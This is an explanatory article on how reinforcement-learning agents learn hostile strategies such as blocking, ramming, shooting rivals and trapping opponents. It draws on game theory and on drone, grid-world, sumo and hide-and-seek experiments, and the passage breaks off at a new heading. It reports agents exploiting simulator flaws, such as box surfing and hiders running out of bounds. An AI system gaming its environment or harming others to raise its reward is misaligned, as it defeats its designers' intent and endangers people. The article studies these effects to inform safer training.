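# Aggression learned by reinforcement-learning agents in competition, and whether it carries over to physical driving

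## What counts as aggression in an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. When several agents learn in the same environment and each one's score depends on what the others do, some of them learn to ram, block, bait or exploit one another, although nobody programmed those moves. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but small physical machines have recently shown some of the same behaviour. Researchers now train road-driving software in much the same way, so it matters whether the behaviour persists outside the simulator. It also matters what people mean by "aggressive", because they use the word in several different senses.

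In a race between two 32-gram drones, both reach a gate almost together. The drone marginally in front swings wide as it enters, forcing the other to the outside and into the gate frame. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) call this a blocking manoeuvre in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They trained the drones to win races and did not reward blocking itself. However, they use "aggressive" to describe the faster line that a drone flies against a live rival, with a top speed of 9.9 metres per second compared with 8.7 once the rival has crashed. Most spectators would probably reserve the word for the swing at the gate.

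### Policies, rewards and games

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A car's policy might take in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and output a steering angle and a throttle setting. The drones' policy is a neural network that takes in 42 numbers describing the drone's own velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the rival's position and velocity. It outputs four numbers, one for thrust and three for rates of turn.

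The reward is the number that an agent receives at each step. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the total reward over time, usually with a discount on what comes later:

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number slightly below one, and E is the average over the ways events might unfold. The reward determines how much of one outcome the agent will trade for another. If a car earns one point per metre and loses fifty points in a collision, then, ignoring discounting, it will collide whenever doing so gains it more than fifty extra metres on average.

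Pasumarti and colleagues reward drones for slightly more than winning, though they describe winning as the sole objective. A drone earns 10 points for each gate it passes in the lead, 5 for each gate it passes from behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It loses a small amount for violent turns, 2 points for a crash that ends its race, and 0.1 for each step in contact with something. On their six-gate track, a drone that leads throughout a lap therefore earns 110 points, and one that follows throughout earns 30, before penalties. No term rewards a drone when a rival crashes or penalizes it for causing the crash.

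In self-play, the other agents are copies or earlier versions of the learner. When a car learns to merge this way, the traffic gets better at guarding gaps as fast as the car gets better at taking them. The drones trained in a similar way, with two separate networks of the same design learning at the same time by racing each other.

Two drivers competing for the last parking space, worth the same to each, are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Traffic as a whole is a general-sum game, because both drivers can get home or both can crash. Pasumarti and colleagues class their drone race as general-sum, and the scoring confirms this. If both drones finish the lap, their scores total 140 points. If the follower passes two gates and hits the third, it ends with 8 points and the leader still has 110, for a total of 118. The crash protects the leader's score, because the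 follower can no longer take the lead and the 80 points that go with it.

Sim-to-real transfer means using a policy trained in simulation on a physical machine, and it is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training there. A car that learned to brake on simulated dry tarmac may brake too late on a wet street. Engineers guard against this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy also works on the real machine. The drones at the gate flew zero-shot. An aggressive move such as blocking may fail on real hardware, or it may work and cause damage that carried a penalty of a tenth of a point in the simulator.

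### Agile, assertive and hostile

Agile driving or flight is motion near the vehicle's physical limits, such as late braking, hard cornering or flying a drone at top speed. A car can be agile alone on a test track. The speed of 9.9 metres per second therefore counts as agility, even though it was reached because of competition with a rival.

Assertive driving means taking gaps and priority firmly. A car that pulls into a roundabout at the first adequate gap is assertive, and so is one that edges forward at a four-way stop when its turn comes. Other people may have to wait or ease off the accelerator, but they aren't necessarily in danger. Timid driving can also cause problems, as when a car that will not merge holds up the traffic behind it.

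Behaviour is hostile if it benefits the agent by putting another at a disadvantage or in danger. For example, a driver is hostile in this sense if they veer towards the next lane to make the car there brake and leave room. Calling behaviour hostile doesn't imply that the agent is angry or breaking the rules, and many sports allow a good deal of hostility.

The confusion arises largely because one manoeuvre can be all of these at once. A racing car that dives down the inside at the limit of grip is agile and is claiming a piece of track. If the move works only because the other driver must leave the road to avoid a crash, it is also hostile.

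### A working test

Hostility can be tested by comparison. Call the agent A and the other party B. Record what A does with B in play, then what the same policy does in the same spot when B is absent or out of the race. The second recording is the baseline. A's action counts as hostile if it meets these conditions:

1. It differs from the baseline.
2. It leaves B with a lower return than the baseline action would have.
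3. It gives A a higher return than the baseline action would have, and B's loss is the source of the gain. Had something shielded B from the loss, A would have been no better off.

The first condition alone is far too broad, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian also behaves differently when the pedestrian is there. The second rules out little in any contest, because the winner of a race lowers the loser's return even when it wins on speed alone. In a strictly zero-sum game, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Whether behavior counts as aggression therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

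In a simulator, we can test whether an action benefits A by affecting B. We replace B with a recording of B's earlier run, which nothing can deflect or damage, and check whether the action still helps A. Flying faster helps as much against the recording as against a live rival, but swinging wide in front of the recording only lengthens A's path.

The drone race shows why the ghost is useful. The paper compares the manoeuvre with a flight against a crashed opponent, in which the drone took a visibly safer line through the gate. This is a sensible baseline because the network always needs a rival's position and velocity as inputs, and a crashed drone still supplies them. But a crash removes both the opponent to block and the need to hurry, since the lead is guaranteed. A drone in a hurry may run wide simply because of its speed. Blocking is the more likely explanation, because the leader stood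 to gain points by obstructing the drone behind it and the obstruction worked, but one illustrated manoeuvre cannot rule out speed.

The test also rightly doesn't count some dangerous conduct as aggression. Another drone in the same experiments, whose reward combined progress along the track with overtaking, transferred badly to the physical world and lost to most opponents. Even so, its odd flying twice caused a rival with a clear lead to crash. B's loss is clear in these crashes, but there is no sign that the drone had learned to benefit from it. A safety engineer should therefore worry about this conduct as bad flying rather than as aggression.

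Aggression is harder to distinguish from assertive driving. If car A edges forward at a junction and car B waits, A gains from B's wait, which on a strict reading meets the third condition. But A has imposed a loss on B only if B had priority, since otherwise the traffic code didn't entitle B to go first. For driving, the test therefore needs to include the rules of priority in its baseline, and some cases will stay in dispute where those rules are vague. Danger is easier to judge, because forcing another car into an emergency stop imposes a loss on it whoever had the right of way.

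### How the definitions for human drivers differ

Road-safety researchers have tried for decades to define aggressive driving in people without reaching agreement. Even the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has used more than one wording. NHTSA's *Aggressive Driving*, an older web page, gives a definition the agency chose after discussions with police and the judiciary: "a combination of moving traffic offenses so as to endanger other persons or property". The definition reflects that origin, since it relies on offences an officer can record. But "so as to" could refer to either a result or a purpose. OSHA's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a page from the US workplace-safety agency, attributes to NHTSA a version without that ambiguity. It covers driving that endangers others or is likely to, and adds a list of acts such as tailgating, sudden stops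 and failure to yield.

In *Understanding Aggressive Driving and Ways to Reduce It*, Finley, Hanson and colleagues (2024) collected about a dozen definitions, including those by the traffic psychologist David Shinar, by Leo Tasca for the Ontario transport ministry, and by the psychologists Chris Dula and Scott Geller. They complained that it is often unclear whether "aggressive" describes the driver's state or the effect of the behaviour, and that NHTSA's offence-based wording does not separate aggressive, unlawful and risky driving. Sorting a few of the definitions by what a roadside observer could record shows the difficulty.

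| Definition | Open to observation | Needs inference |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, older wording | Several moving offences; danger to people or property | Purpose, if "so as to" means purpose |
| NHTSA, later wording | Driving far outside safe norms that puts others in unnecessary danger | Nothing about the driver's mind |
| Shinar | Tailgating, honking, running red lights, obstructing others | Frustration as the cause |
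| Tasca | Conduct likely to raise the risk of a collision | Deliberateness; impatience, annoyance, hostility or a wish to save time |
| Dula and Geller | Any behaviour of a driver at the wheel | Intent to cause physical or psychological harm |
| Finley and colleagues | Unsafe driving that affects others | Deliberateness; ill intention or disregard for safety |

Finley and colleagues treat aggression as behaviour and leave out emotion, which suits a learning agent well. They keep intention, though they acknowledge that nobody can know it through observation alone and that most crash data do not include it. They reasonably keep it because they otherwise could not distinguish a driver who cuts in to gain a place from one who forgot to check the mirror.

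Their other requirement is that the behaviour affect someone else. *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, adopted the same definition after consulting an expert panel. The panel concluded that speeding on an empty open road did not seem aggressive, but that deliberately speeding around other people, with apparent disregard for their safety, did. This is the distinction between agile and hostile behaviour applied to human drivers, except that it requires only disregard, and the driver need not gain anything. The resulting category is very wide. In a national survey of 3,020 US drivers, 96 per cent reported at least one of 21 aggressive or road-rage behaviours in the past year and 92 per cent reported something the researchers classed as trying to get ahead, but only 11 per cent reported violence.

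Shinar distinguishes instrumental aggression from hostile aggression. Drivers use instrumental aggression, such as cutting in, weaving or honking at whoever blocks the road, because they expect it to help them move ahead. Hostile aggression vents anger by hurting the person who caused the frustration, whether or not that solves anything. For a learning agent, "hostile" instead means gaining at another's expense, which is much closer to Shinar's instrumental aggression. His hostile aggression has no obvious counterpart in a policy that acts only to raise its return.

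Most experiments on human drivers start with the driver's state of mind and then measure conduct. Su, Woodman and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance*, reviewed 34 studies with 1,731 participants. The studies typically asked people to recall angry memories and then drive a simulator, as Highways Magazine's *Aggressive driving study could help keep roads calm* reports. Science 2.0's *What Aggressive Driving Means For Automated Cars* (2023) wrongly presented the work as a single simulator experiment. In a pooled analysis of eight of the studies, aggressive driving was on average 5.32 km/h faster than driving in the control groups (95 per cent confidence interval 3.27 to 7.37). In five studies with only 136 participants in total, aggressive driving involved 2.51 times more errors, with a wide interval of 1.32 to 3.71.

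Those figures may help a car recognise an angry driver nearby, which is one of the uses the researchers have in mind, but they are less useful for deciding whether a given act is hostile. A driver who is late may also go five kilometres an hour faster, and the expert panel would not count that as aggression on an empty road.

The distinction between feeling and conduct also matters in research on humans. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* used one questionnaire to measure how readily drivers become angry and another to measure how they express it, then recorded average speed, time spent speeding and accidents in a simulated drive. The same driving measures can be taken from a driving policy, but it cannot answer the questionnaires. None of its 42 inputs and four outputs corresponds to anger, and intention, which any claim of taunting would depend on, is just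 as hard to find in them.

With a policy, unlike a human driver, an experimenter can repeat the same point on the track as often as necessary, with the rival racing, crashed or replaced by a ghost, and can read the exact reward that shaped the behaviour. The third condition of the test can therefore partly fill the role that Finley and colleagues give to intention. A policy that has learned to benefit from a rival's trouble stops benefiting when the rival can no longer be hurt, whereas one that cuts across a rival by accident gains nothing from that trouble in the first place.

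## Why does training against other agents reward hostile strategies?

A policy learns to benefit from a rival's trouble when its own return rises as the rival's falls. Sometimes the designer creates that link, for example by rewarding the margin of victory. It can also arise from the situation, when two agents compete for something only one can have. Economists and biologists developed most of the theory to explain lobbying, auctions and animal fights. Much of it also applies to learning agents, because it is based on payoffs and assumes little about who receives them.

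### When harming a rival pays

Suppose that agent A's reward is its own payoff minus a fraction *a* of B's payoff. A can take an action that costs A an amount *c* and costs B an amount *h*. A's own payoff falls by *c*, but the amount subtracted for B falls by *a* × *h*, so the action raises A's reward whenever

*a* × *h* > *c*

For example, suppose a racing car brakes early in a corner and loses 2 points, while the car stuck behind it loses 5. If *a* is zero, the first car only loses by braking early. It breaks even at *a* = 0.4 and gains 3 points at *a* = 1. That gain would disappear if the other car lost nothing, so the move is hostile by the working test.

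When *a* is 1, A's reward is the gap between the two payoffs. If B's reward has the same form, the two rewards always add up to zero. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that this change makes any two-player game zero-sum, even one in which both players could originally have gained. For example, two delivery vans could both finish their rounds early, but if the designer rewards each van for its lead over the other, a van gains as much when the other loses a minute as when it saves a minute itself.

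### Why the incentive weakens with more rivals

*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) describes contests in which each player's objective is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. With *n* players, harming one rival by *h* lowers that average by only *h*/(*n* − 1), so it raises the player's objective only if *h*/(*n* − 1) exceeds the player's own loss, *c*. The car that brakes early gains 3 points in a two-car race and half a point in a three-car race, but loses a third of a point in a four-car race.

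Blocking one rival also benefits the others. In the three-car race, the third car gains 3.5 points without doing anything, because both of its competitors have lost ground. Every car would therefore prefer another car to do the blocking. For this reason, Konrad (2000) concluded in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* that sabotage in lobbying is a "small number" phenomenon.

The same thing happens when agents compete for a single prize. In the model used in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024), a contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total output. Suppose one contestant can either halve a rival's output or raise its own by half, and that all contestants start equal:

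| Contestants | Chance at the start | After halving one rival's output | After raising its own by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 14% |

With these numbers, sabotage beats self-improvement only in a duel. In a field of ten it achieves almost nothing.

Biologists have reached similar results. Schaffer (1988) showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that evolution favours harming competitors more strongly as the population shrinks. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) explain that an animal that harms others at random in a population of *N* receives only 1/*N* of the resulting relief from competition, so its share is larger in a smaller population. They call such harm selfish rather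 than spiteful because the animal benefits overall. Hostile behaviour in a learned policy is selfish in the same sense.

The incentive to harm a rival weakens as the field grows only if the reward averages over rivals. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) includes a model of spiteful bidders at an auction who subtract a weighted sum of all their competitors' payoffs from their own, so harm to one competitor counts in full however many others there are. Even in a large field, two cars contesting third place far from the rest have nearly the same incentives as two cars alone on the track.

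### Hostility with no reward for harm

Many reward schemes contain no term for a rival's losses. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026), for example, rewards simulated cars for reaching their own waypoints and penalizes them for collisions, but doesn't reward them for harming others. Hostility can still increase an agent's reward under such a scheme. The standard illustration is the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used to explain animal fights. Game theorists also call it chicken, after the contest in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses.

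Two animals want the same prize, worth 4 points. An animal playing hawk fights for it, while one playing dove gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that subtracts 10 points, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 points on average.

| | B plays hawk | B plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays hawk** | A gets −3, B gets −3 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
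| **A plays dove** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A hawk that meets a dove takes the 2 points the dove would otherwise have had, though neither animal gains from the other's injuries themselves.

Suppose B always plays hawk. A gets −3 by fighting and 0 by giving way, so A gives way. B then gets 4 as a hawk and would get only 2 as a dove, so B keeps playing hawk. A pair of strategies like this, where neither side can gain by changing alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Swapping the roles gives another, so the game has two equilibria in which one side always yields.

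There is also a mixed equilibrium. In a large population, let *p* be the share of animals that play hawk. The average payoffs are:

- hawk: −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*
- dove: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

Hawks and doves earn the same when *p* = 0.4. Hawks earn more than doves when they are rarer than that, so their numbers grow, and less when they are more common, so their numbers shrink. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, and 16 per cent of meetings end in a fight. Everyone then earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 they would earn if nobody played hawk. A population of doves doesn't last because the first hawk to appear in it earns 4.

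Which equilibrium emerges depends on whether the players can tell their roles apart. Two separately trained networks can specialize, one as hawk and one as dove. A single network that plays against copies of itself should tend towards the mixed equilibrium, unless the copies can observe a difference between themselves, such as which is nearer the prize.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, combined this game with the relative reward. They subtracted a fraction *a* of the opponent's payoff from each animal's own, and found that the share of hawks becomes (prize/cost) × (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 100 per cent. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 10, even a small *a* makes a large difference:

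| *a* | Share playing hawk | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff before the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 24% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 0.2 |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) or more | 100% | 100% | −3 |

They checked the formula by simulating 1,000 individuals with a different prize and cost, and the number of hawks converged to the predicted value from every starting point they tried. The parameter *a* measures how much survival depends on beating the current opponent rather than doing well on average. This suggests that developers who keep whichever policy wins its head-to-head matches may encourage hawks even when the reward has no relative term.

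Treating a rival as an adversary doesn't always make an agent aggressive. Hargreaves Heap and Seven studied players who choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule designed for zero-sum games. In the hawk-dove game these players choose dove, because a dove never gets less than 0 and a hawk can get −3. Two players who follow the rule earn 2 each, more than the 1.2 they would average in the mixed equilibrium. A policy that expects the worst from others may therefore be docile, whereas rewarding an agent for the gap between its own payoff and its rival's favors hawk.

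### Two agents that only had to cross paths

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found that two agents on a 64-by-64 grid developed fixed roles. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite edge. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. An agent received a reward for reaching its target, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame. It received no reward for delaying the other agent.

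Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available move. It received images marking its own position, the other agent's position and the target edge, along with recent frames so that it could detect movement.

Although the layouts were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight to its target and the other learned to work around the first. The yielding agent stepped aside when they met head-on and waited when their paths crossed. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

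Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this by ranking the payoffs. Going straight while the other agent avoids you is best, avoiding is second best and colliding is worst. If one agent goes straight, the other does best to avoid it. Neither can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so this outcome is one of the one-sided equilibria of the hawk-dove game. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports the same pattern in the game of chicken. Of two simple learners, one ended up never yielding and the other always yielding, and small differences in their starting parameters decided which was which.

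The grid experiment has serious limits. Reddi and Vinnicombe describe the paths the agents settled on but give no reward values, number of training runs or measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear how reliably the roles emerged or how much the yielding agent lost. They also proposed the payoff ranking after seeing the result and did not test it. They could, for example, have changed the collision penalty to see whether the roles disappeared.

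Their use of "aggressive" for the agent that goes straight is also questionable. It would presumably take the same path across an empty grid, so its behaviour fails the first condition of the working test and is closer to assertive driving than to hostility. The experiment supports the claim that equal rewards can produce unequal roles better than the claim that agents learn to do harm.

Unequal roles can still be dangerous if chance decides them, because two agents that each learned to go straight in separate training runs would probably collide if they met. Roles are safer when they depend on something both agents can see. In the intersection simulated in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car nearer the centre sped up and crossed first, while a car further away waited for the others to clear. Policies trained this way had at most one collision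 in any set of 500 runs, compared with up to eleven for policies trained by single-agent methods.

### Scarcity, weak opponents and arms races

Scarcity makes hostility more rewarding by raising the value of the prize relative to the harm from fighting. In the hawk-dove game without relative rewards, the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the harm. If the prize rises from 4 to 8 and the harm stays at 10, the share doubles to 80 per cent. Once the prize is worth more than the harm, fighting is the best choice whatever the other side does. A driver loses almost nothing by missing one of many empty parking spaces, but may find the last space worth risking a damaged bumper.

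A fixed supply also means that whatever a rival doesn't take is left for others. Patel and colleagues analysed a model in which holding more territory puts an animal at a disadvantage, but crowding out neighbours leaves more room for the survivors' offspring. The territory size at equilibrium was inversely proportional to the population. Experiments with learning agents that gather a simulated resource have tested the effect of scarcity more directly.

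An agent can learn hostile strategies by exploiting fixed weaknesses in its opponents. If the other cars in training always brake when something veers towards them, a car that tries veering will find the lane open every time, so it can learn to veer without being rewarded for frightening anyone. Veering works only if the other car brakes, which makes it particularly risky to carry over to drivers who might not.

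An agent can also create a weakness in its opponent. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, some agents took account of how their opponent was learning. In the game of chicken, one such agent could get its opponent to yield almost every time while mostly refusing to yield itself. This resembles a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Once the other driver sees that the car can't turn, the only sensible response is to swerve.

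Developers sometimes encourage exploitation deliberately. In league play, a form of self-play, the main agent trains against a varied pool of opponents that includes agents trained in other ways. The pool may contain "exploiters", which are trained to find the main agent's weaknesses. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes combining an exploiter's ordinary reward with the main agent's estimate of its own prospects, so that the exploiter receives more reward when that estimate falls. Only the exploiters receive this relative reward, but the main agent has to learn to defend itself against them.

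When both sides learn, the result can be an arms race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that as one agent's strategy changes, so does the best strategy for the others. Suppose a car learns to pass on the inside. Its rival now benefits from blocking the inside. The car then benefits from feinting to the inside and passing on the outside, and the rival from waiting until the car commits. An agent that trained alone would have no reason to learn blocks or feints, because they are useless on an empty track.

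An arms race need not be hostile, since the best response to a faster rival is sometimes to drive faster. Much depends on whether slowing the rival down is easier than speeding up. Early in training, when every agent can still get much faster, improving its own speed is probably the better strategy. Once two agents have both reached the limits of their vehicles, they have little to gain except by slowing each other down.

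### When the theory predicts no hostility

Repeated play can make peace worthwhile, because a player who gains by hostility now may suffer retaliation later. Suppose the same two animals play hawk-dove again and again, and discount payoffs by a factor of γ per meeting. If both always share, each earns 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ). An animal that plays hawk against a sharing partner earns 4 once. If the partner then plays hawk forever, the first animal can do no better than give way and earn nothing more. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 4, or γ ≥ 0.5.

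Even where peace is possible, agents may not learn it. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studied populations of selfish learners in repeated social dilemmas. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied, it approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the others to find cooperation profitable.

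A long training run doesn't count as repeated play in this sense either. An agent may race the same opponent a million times, but its return usually counts only the rewards from the current race, and it usually has no record of who blocked it in the last one. In that case, retaliation in the next race can't affect the return the agent is trying to raise in this one. Strangers on a road have the same problem because they will probably never meet again.

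Sanctions can work even if the same opponents never meet again. If a referee fines an animal 1 point each time it plays hawk, the share of hawks at the mixed equilibrium falls from 40 to 20 per cent. With a fine of more than 2 points, dove is the better choice against either opponent, and hawks disappear. If the referee catches only half of the hawks, the fine has to exceed 4 points to eliminate them.

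A training designer can act as that referee by building penalties into the reward. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), a simulated driver loses 30 points for entering a zebra crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian, even if nobody is hurt, and 40 for a collision. Leaving punishment to the competitors is riskier. *Punishment*, an article on how punishment may have evolved, raises the possibility that punishers benefit simply by bringing a competitor down, whether or not the target did anything wrong, which would make punishment another form of hostility.

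Collision penalties also deter hostility if they fall on whoever causes the collision. Suppose two cars reach a junction, B has priority, and A bears the full penalty of 10 if both go. If both go, each still has an even chance of a prize worth 4, so B averages 2 and A averages 2 − 10 = −8. B now does better by going whatever A does, so A's best response is to yield. There is no longer an equilibrium in which A forces its way through and B gives way.

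Driving simulators differ in how closely they follow this principle. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an offending car is stopped after a collision or a red-light violation, so it can't continue towards its goal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler reward, in which a car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, whoever was at fault. If a car can reach its goal only by hitting another once, it still gains 0.25 overall, and the car it hits also loses 0.75.

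Assigning fault won't prevent hostility if the rewards are also relative. Suppose B's reward is its own payoff minus A's. If A yields at the junction, B's reward is 4 − 0 = 4. If they collide and A is penalized, B's reward is 2 − (−8) = 10. B would then do best by luring A into a collision that counts as A's fault.

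## What hostile behaviour have simulated experiments produced?

Most of the well-known examples of hostility between learning agents come from four papers published between 2017 and 2019. In these experiments, simulated agents shot at each other over apples, knocked each other down, walled each other in and won games by lying on the floor. In some cases the agents had to fight to earn rewards, and in others they could earn points peacefully. The papers also differ in how well they show that an agent benefited from the harm it did.

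### Shooting rivals when apples are scarce

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether scarcity leads to conflict. Two agents shared a small grid world, and each earned 1 point for every apple it collected. Apples grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappeared from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so an agent's only reason to do it was to have the apples to itself.

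Each agent was a deep Q-network that treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of play after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents fired more when apples were scarce, and also when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences emerged early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

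Agents fought more when being hit was more harmful, whereas in the hawk-dove game more harmful fights produce fewer hawks. The results differ because an agent collecting apples, unlike a hawk, gains directly from the harm to its rival.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, probably because shooting takes time now and brings extra apples only later. Agents with larger neural networks fired more as well. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, which an agent can do while almost ignoring the other player. When apples were very abundant, even the agents that valued the future most did not learn to fight, because they couldn't collect the apples as fast as they grew back.

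The firing rate is an imperfect measure of hostility because it counts misses as well as hits and includes some shots fired at random. Even late in training, an agent took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and firing was one of eight actions, so an agent that had learned never to fire would still do so about once in 80 steps.

Leibo and colleagues got better evidence by playing policies trained with scarce apples and long removals against policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals. In most cases where individual and shared interests conflicted, the results formed a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive policy earned more against a peaceful partner than a peaceful policy did, and the peaceful partner earned less. Two aggressive policies took turns removing each other, so each at least had some time alone with the apples.

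These results meet the second and third conditions of the working test. Firing the beam produces no apples, so it helps an agent only by stopping its rival from collecting them. The firing rate covers only the time when both agents were in play, so the experiment has no baseline for the first condition. But an agent alone would only waste time by firing, so this is probably a case of learned hostility.

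### Wrestling, blocking and dodging

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, gave their agents simulated bodies. Some were humanoids and others were four-legged "ants". Pairs of agents learned four games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents:

- In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring.
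- In a race, two agents start face to face and each tries to reach the opposite side first.
- In a blocking game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In a penalty shootout, one agent kicks and the other defends the goal.

The winner usually received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. If a sumo bout ended in a draw, both agents lost 1,000, so the game was not strictly zero-sum and neither agent could benefit from playing for a draw.

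A humanoid that cannot stand up will almost never win by chance, so Bansal and colleagues added rewards for simple skills such as standing and walking, and a small penalty for hard impacts. They reduced both to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, a collision changed an agent's reward only if it affected the result.

Humanoid agents trained in sumo wrestling learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In a different run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other to step aside at the edge of the ring. Ant-like agents in the race used their legs to topple their rivals. In the shootout, the kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the defender.

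Sumo wrestlers are supposed to knock each other down, so the reward explains the hostility and only the technique is surprising. Toppling a rival in the race is more interesting because an ant could win by running. The move probably passes the test, since a fallen rival can't reach the other side first. But the ant might just be running straight ahead and toppling whatever is in its way. To rule this out, we would need to see what the same ant does on an empty course and how often it knocks over a rival it could have gone around.

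Stepping aside at the edge also passes the test if the charging agent then runs out of the ring and loses, although most people would call this defence.

Bansal and colleagues showed that much of what the agents learned came from competition. In sumo, agents that received the extra rewards for movement throughout training learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. They lost heavily to agents that were rewarded only for winning during most of their training.

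The agents also learned non-hostile skills from fighting, such as keeping their balance, which is useful even without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo-trained humanoid to simulated wind, with no opponent present, and compared it with a humanoid trained only to walk. In the weakest wind, the sumo-trained humanoid stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

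### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the most elaborate arms race of the four. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an area with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received points for using boxes or ramps.

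The teams went through six stages of strategy:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" the box to the fort.
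6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort.

Box surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were not on the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could hold on to it and move both of them. Baker and colleagues had expected the arms race to end when the hiders locked away the ramps. They list box surfing among several ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Hiders, for example, sometimes ran out of the environment while shielding themselves with boxes.

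Applied strictly, the working test has the odd result that even hiding is hostile in hide-and-seek, because a fort helps the hiders only by blocking the seekers' view. A goalkeeper's save would be hostile for the same reason. When one side's whole task is to frustrate the other, it's more informative to ask whether an agent merely avoids its opponent or takes away the opponent's ability to act. In this narrower sense, locking the ramps so the seekers can't use them is closer to hostility than running behind a wall.

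Baker and colleagues found a much clearer case in a variant with food. Two seekers earned points by collecting 50 food pellets, and three hiders lost the same number of points. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap once the others were clear. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

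Trapping the seekers was hostile by any reasonable version of the test. The hiders touched the seekers only to restrain them, and the trap helped the hiders only if it kept the seekers from the food. However, the designers made trapping easier by freezing the seekers for half the game, and an agent that could resist would be harder to push into a corner.

Box surfing wouldn't work for a real robot, which needs something to push against. But penning in a rival requires only ordinary physics, so a better simulator wouldn't prevent it.

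Even so, an agent may be unable to use a skill outside the game where it learned it. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of object. The agents did slightly better than those without hide-and-seek experience on three tasks, but not on the other two, which included building a shelter. OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a web page about the experiment, explains that an agent could move boxes precisely during hide-and-seek but could not use that skill elsewhere after a little retraining.

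### Winning by lying down

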